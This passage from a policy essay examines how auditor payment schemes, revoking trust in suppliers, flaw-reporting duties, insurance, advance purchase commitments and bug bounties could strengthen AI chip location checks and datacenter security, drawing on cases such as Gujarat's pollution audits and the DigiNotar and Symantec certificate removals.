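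NVIDIA denied the accusation the same day. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a longer reply the following week, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argued that a control wired into a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the US government a way to read them. Researchers soon found serious weaknesses in that chip. Reber did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to.

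Reber's argument is convincing against a kill switch, since anyone who stole access to it could turn off other people's computers. It is weaker against a location check, which only needs the chip to sign a reply. Agreeing to install Fleet Intelligence also means less now that NVIDIA requires foreign neoclouds to do so. NVIDIA can't easily prove that its denial is true, because outsiders can't inspect the whole design.

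A government doesn't need proof of a backdoor to prefer its own standard. For example, it might believe there is a 2% chance each year that a rival will shut down the country's imported chips and cause $50 billion of damage. That is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, so a separate standard costing $500 million a year would seem worth paying for, even if the chips have no such weakness. Once each country certifies only its own security modules, chipmakers have to build two versions, and each country's checking services accept only its own certificates. Local vendors then have a reason to defend the rule that keeps foreign competitors out.

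American trade groups use this risk as an argument against the Chip Security Act. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members sell American chips and cloud services, predicts in DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". The council's members would like fewer obligations, but the prediction is believable because the regulator cited the proposal even though it was not law.

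Distrust is only one of China's reasons to replace NVIDIA. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and connects the growth of Chinese-made chips with the country's wish for an independent industry. The US government may have allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, but most of them must stay outside mainland China.

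An open root of trust such as Caliptra could reduce some of the suspicion, because Chinese engineers could study the design and even manufacture it. They would still have to check that an imported chip matched the published design, and that nothing else in the chip could override it. They might also object that the four companies with votes on Caliptra are all American.

The history of railways suggests that incompatible standards can last if nobody needs to connect the systems that use them. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s but soon settled on one, because railway companies wanted to run trains on each other's lines. Spain still has a different gauge from France, and the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has deterred it from changing. Companies replace chips much sooner than track, so the hardware would be easier to change. But the United States and China have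 little commercial reason to make their security modules compatible, and may not need to until they sign a treaty that requires each to check the other's chips.

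## Changing who pays, who tests and who is liable

The owner of a GPU fleet may keep an outdated safeguard, and an accounting firm may write a lenient SOC 2 report, because most of the harm falls on someone else. Governments and large customers can change these incentives by paying the auditor themselves, no longer accepting suppliers' unverified claims, holding vendors liable for flaws, buying safeguards that have no private customer, or letting outsiders attack a product and publish the results. Only the first of these approaches is supported by a large randomised experiment.

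### An experiment with factory auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories hire environmental auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could close a factory that broke the limits and ban an auditor that lied. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

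Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the rules. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked 233 at random for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
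- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly. Other plants paid about $480 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The more accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

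Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

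The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* expresses as a 28% cut. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The average fall also depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it.

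Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The other changes seem to depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software to choose auditors so that officials can't influence the choice.

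The closest equivalent for AI is counting chips. Each GPU has a serial number, so a second inspector can visit a datacenter in Malaysia ten days later and check the first inspector's list. With 300 foreign datacenters, $50,000 per inspection and a recheck of one in five, the programme would cost $18 million a year, or $18 per chip if it covered a million chips. BIS could collect this as a fee on exports, and could use a similar fee to pay the independent operator that CSET wants for timing servers.

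Results from factories might not carry over to security audits. Two competent teams that try to steal a model's weights may get different results, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the first team had been lazy. Random rechecks are also less likely to catch an auditor with few clients. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have had a 96% chance of at least one recheck. An auditor with a single AI lab as its client would have only a 20% chance, so a regulator would have to recheck nearly every lab to match those odds.

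Random assignment is also harder when few firms can do the work and each has to learn a complicated business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. The threat of punishment may be the hardest thing to copy. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, but the White House accord with AI companies has no penalties.

### Taking a supplier off the trusted list

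When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for this by signing a certificate. The bank pays the authority, and the authority pays an auditor to check its work, much as software companies pay for their own SOC 2 audits. But browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust. If they drop one, its certificates become nearly worthless because visitors to sites that use them see a warning.

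In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the computers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. The attack may have exposed up to 300,000 people in Iran, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. SANS reported that investigators found a weak password, outdated software and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined. DigiNotar's website listed an outdated audit by PricewaterhouseCoopers, and Schultze (2011) asked in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* whether a current one existed.

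Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar completely. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives the reasons. DigiNotar had discovered some of the fake certificates six weeks earlier, including some for Mozilla's own site, and hadn't told Mozilla. Nobody knew how many others existed, and attackers were already using the fakes. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for a Dutch government programme, because the government's security team believed they were safe. The government changed its mind after auditing the company, and Mozilla dropped the exemption within days. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September. According to SecurityWeek, the final investigation found that the intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and altered the logs.

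Symantec was much harder to remove. In January 2015 its brands accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates, according to Google. That year it emerged that Symantec had issued about 2,600 certificates nobody had requested, some of them for google.com. Google then required it to record every new certificate in public logs, as *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018) recounts. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer posted a list of suspicious Symantec certificates he had found in such logs.

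The investigation that followed showed how little the paid audits had achieved. Symantec let four outside companies issue certificates and relied mainly on audits to supervise them. One of the four had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and another had used an unlicensed auditor, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. Symantec's own auditors did report that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that nobody was reviewing the system logs, but Mozilla admits it didn't object when it received those reports.

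Google wrote in March 2017 that an initial 127 bad certificates had grown to at least 30,000. Mozilla's page lists 127 confirmed cases, and 30,000 is roughly how many certificates the four companies had issued in total. Nobody showed that most of them were bad, but the companies' own records were too unreliable to rule it out.

Google first wanted to start rejecting Symantec's certificates in August 2017. Symantec objected that large customers depended on them in ways the customers hadn't documented. Some devices, for example, would accept only certificates that traced back to Symantec. Google's final timetable, in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), had Chrome reject the older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from that October, 21 months after Ayer's post. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in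 the company, a price that suggests Symantec's customers were still worth a lot.

Browser makers could act where auditors hadn't because Symantec wasn't their client. They would lose no fees by removing it, but they might lose users if fraudulent certificates let criminals read people's messages. The public logs contained evidence that anyone could check, and websites could buy replacement certificates from other authorities. Removing Symantec was still risky because people who see an error in only one browser tend to blame the browser, so Google and Mozilla settled on similar dates.

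A dominant browser maker could use this power unfairly. A reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent websites would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that no authority has a right to a place on the list and that leaving DigiNotar there would have put far more people at risk. He was probably right about DigiNotar. Browser makers can provide some protection against unfair removals by publishing their evidence and timetable, as Google did with Symantec.

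BIS could keep a similar list of the auditors and checking services whose reports it accepts. The threat of removal would be credible only if several suppliers could do each job. Nobody could drop NVIDIA's root of trust as Mozilla dropped DigiNotar, because only NVIDIA's keys can authenticate NVIDIA's chips, and open designs such as Caliptra don't change that for chips already in use. Regulators could also copy an early Google proposal to limit new Symantec certificates to nine months so that later changes could happen quickly. If BIS approved each type of location check for a year at a time, companies would have less reason to build everything around one type.

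### Making vendors report and fix flaws

Until recently, a vendor that discovered an attack on its product could usually decide whom to tell. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act removes much of that choice for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month. The duty also covers products that were already on the market, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026).

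Most of the other rules apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely and handle flaws throughout a product's life, and some security products may need an outside assessment before sale, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chipmaker with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €2.5 billion, which is enough to influence its budget.

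*Get Ready*, by the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), predicts that the reporting duty will increase pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell customers about them. The duty is only three months old, so it's too early to know. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned that the duty would give governments a collection of unfixed flaws that spies would want to steal or use. The law also gives cautious vendors a reason not to look too hard for flaws, because they have to report only the ones they know about.

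The act should cover a GPU and its firmware, but it may not help much with location checks. It defines an exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. A smuggler who defeats the location check on his own chip is the owner, so the definition may not apply. Like most security law, it is written for cases where the owner is the victim. A US law on location checks would need its own reporting duty, which should apply when a vendor learns that an owner has bypassed the check.

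The act also doesn't compensate anyone. A separate EU directive lets individuals sue for injury, property damage or data loss caused by defective products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. It wouldn't help an AI lab if someone stole its model through a flaw in a security product, and the lab's contract with the vendor may well limit what it can recover.

### Insurers as inspectors

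If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, many will buy insurance, which gives insurers a reason to care about those companies' security. Two decades ago, *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* set out the hope that insurers would look for good measures of risk and offer discounts to customers who protected themselves well.

Whether insurance encourages companies to buy effective safeguards depends on whether the insurer can confirm that they work. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of losing $10 million to an attack, and a safeguard costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, so an uninsured company should buy it. A fully insured company would save nothing by buying it if the premium stayed the same. If the insurer can confirm that the safeguard works and cuts the annual premium by $400,000, the company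 buys it, and each gains an average of $100,000 a year.

Theorists have reached mixed conclusions about whether insurance improves security. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites several models in which insurance lowers the security of connected systems while saving each customer money. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) proves that insurance can make customers invest more in security under certain conditions, which seem to describe an insurer that estimates the harm better than the customer does. Insurers plausibly have that advantage for ransomware, where they see thousands of claims, but it is much less plausible for the theft of model weights.

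The field evidence is modest. Marsh McLennan's comparison of questionnaires with claims shows that insurers can learn which precautions matter. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes insurers as private regulators that help their customers choose security measures. But in 2021 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. Insurers became stricter around that time, after heavy ransomware losses, and many began to refuse customers who didn't use a second proof of identity at login.

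Insurance for AI systems is newer still. AIUC, a San Francisco start-up, insures AI agents and certifies them against its own standard, AIUC-1. Its co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He has a point, because an insurer that certifies a bad product has to pay the claims, which a SOC 2 auditor does not. The incentive weakens if AIUC passes most of the losses on to other insurers. AIUC also earns more if more companies feel they need its certificate.

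Some established insurers are adding explicit AI cover to existing policies. Others can use standard wording, issued in January 2026, to exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports only early signs that insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering cover.

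An exclusion gives companies a reason to be more careful, because they must pay for any harm themselves, but only up to the value of what they own. AIUC, an insurer with reason to estimate high, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. A start-up worth $2 billion would go bankrupt after paying 2% of that, so it has little reason to prevent the other 98%. A law requiring AI companies to carry a minimum amount of insurance would help, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

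None of this gives anyone a reason to insure a location check. A Malaysian cloud company doesn't lose money when its chips end up in China, unless it faces a fine or loses access to new chips, and insurers generally won't pay fines for deliberate lawbreaking. Insurance is more promising for datacenter security, but only for the losses a lab would have to pay for. If other victims of a theft can't sue the lab, the insurer has no reason to consider their losses when it sets its requirements.

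### Buying what nobody else will buy

Liability can't create a market for a safeguard such as a tamper-resistant workload meter, because nobody is yet liable for lacking one. A government could buy it instead. The simplest way is to pay a vendor to develop it, but then taxpayers bear the loss if it doesn't work. If the government offers a prize or commits in advance to buy a working meter, it pays only if a vendor delivers one.

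The best-known advance commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards supplying them to poor countries. A manufacturer had to meet a published medical standard and promise to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the fund doubled the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed up in 2010. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

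Critics such as Doctors Without Borders objected that the money went to two rich companies whose vaccines were already nearly finished. Michael Kremer, an economist who had helped develop the idea, and two colleagues replied that coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years sooner than for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. The two vaccines differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The case is better evidence that a commitment can speed up a product engineers already know how to make than that it can produce an invention.

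Suppose a vendor would have to spend $300 million to develop a workload meter for chips. A government promises $500 for each of the first million chips whose meters pass a test, and building the meter into each chip costs $100. A successful vendor would make $400 million before development costs, so it should go ahead if it thinks it has at least a 75% chance of success. If it thinks its chance is only 50%, the government would have to promise $700 per chip. Either way, the public pays nothing if no meter passes.

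The government has to write the test before the product exists, and vendors will build whatever passes it. In the two-task model, paying for a list of features would add features without making the product stronger. The Department of Defense's preference for computers with a TPM got the chips into PCs, but it didn't get anyone to use them. A better test for a meter would be to give skilled attackers 50 samples for a year and pay the vendor only if the attackers couldn't falsify the count without leaving traces. That would be expensive, but much cheaper than buying a million meters that don't work.

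Vendors would also have to believe the promise. The US government withdrew its January 2025 rule on protecting AI models abroad after four months, and a company that had started designing hardware for it would have lost its market. The vaccine donors made their promise credible by signing binding agreements, and the World Bank guaranteed the money.

Prizes suit smaller problems. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, so DARPA paid no prize. It offered $2 million the following year, and five vehicles completed the course. A prize for forging the training snapshots that a verifier replays, or for a method that defeats every forgery, could be similarly cheap.

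### Letting outsiders attack the product

As an outsider, Ayer could investigate Symantec without its permission or money because the evidence was in a public log. For most security products, an outsider needs the product itself, time to study it and the right to publish the findings.

Many companies pay bounties to people who report flaws. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited outsiders to attack five of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 flaws that qualified for payment. The programme cost $150,000, or about $1,100 per flaw. The defence secretary, Ash Carter, estimated that hiring a firm for the usual audit would have cost more than $1 million. Websites are unusually easy to test, though, because anyone with a browser can try.

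AI chips are expensive, and attacking one may take a laboratory, so a bounty for defeating location checks would have to come with chips to practise on. BIS could lend GPUs to university teams and offer $1 million to any team that makes a chip in one country appear to be in another. Apple already offers up to that amount for the most serious attacks on the cloud system that runs its AI features, and publishes the software so that researchers can examine it. An unclaimed bounty would be only weak evidence that the check is strong, because a smuggler who could make $10,000 on each of 10,000 chips would gain $100 million by keeping a working method secret.

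Some vendors have used contracts to stop customers publishing reviews or test results. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, told customers they could not publish reviews without its consent. In 1999 it cited this rule when it demanded that *Network World* magazine retract an unfavourable review of the company's firewall. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using the clause. In August 2018 Intel released a security update that could slow down its processors, and the update's licence forbade customers to publish speed comparisons. Intel dropped the restriction within days, after an outcry.

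Such clauses make the lemons problem worse, because they stop the few buyers who have measured a product's quality from sharing what they found. Researchers have had more legal protection since 2016, when an exemption from the US law against breaking digital locks began to cover good-faith security research. But officials have to renew the exemption every three years, and it doesn't override a contract. Governments could refuse to accept any safeguard whose contract forbids buyers to publish test results. They could also give vendors a fixed time, such as 90 days, to fix a flaw before it is published.

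Publication is riskier when nobody can fix the flaw. If a researcher finds a mistake in code permanently built into the chip, giving the vendor 90 days before publication won't help, and the details could help every smuggler with an affected chip. It makes sense then to tell the regulator everything and the public only which chips are affected. Keeping the flaw completely secret would be worse, since buyers would keep choosing the chip and BIS would keep trusting the chip's reports.

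### Which problem each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Overbuilding | Underbuilding | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central payment and rechecks of auditors | A little, if rechecks show that some audits reveal nothing | Yes, where a second inspector can check the result and someone will punish violations | No |
| Power to withdraw trust | No | Yes, because weak suppliers could lose the whole market | Yes, if customers have somewhere else to go |
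| Duties to report and fix flaws | No, and they add paperwork | Yes, for flaws that hurt the product's owner | A little, because reports show which products to replace |
| Insurance | Possibly, if insurers drop requirements that don't reduce claims | Only for losses the customer has to pay for | A little, if discounts help pay for a replacement |
| Advance purchase | No, and a bad test would make it worse | Yes, including safeguards with no private buyer | No, and the first winner may become the standard |
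| Bounties and freedom to publish | Yes, for products that don't do what the vendor says | Yes, because buyers can see more of a product's strength | A little, because a published attack is a reason to switch |

Most of these remedies push vendors to build more, so they do little about safeguards that were never worth their cost. To remove those, a regulator could give each requirement an end date and renew it only if evidence shows it works. If BIS required location checks for three years, it could use that time to compare surprise inspections at datacenters with and without the checks. If inspectors found as many missing chips at datacenters with the checks as at those without, the requirement would lapse unless an official was willing to defend it in public. The firms that sold the checks would object, but they would have to dispute the inspection results, not just warn about what might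 happen if the checks ended.
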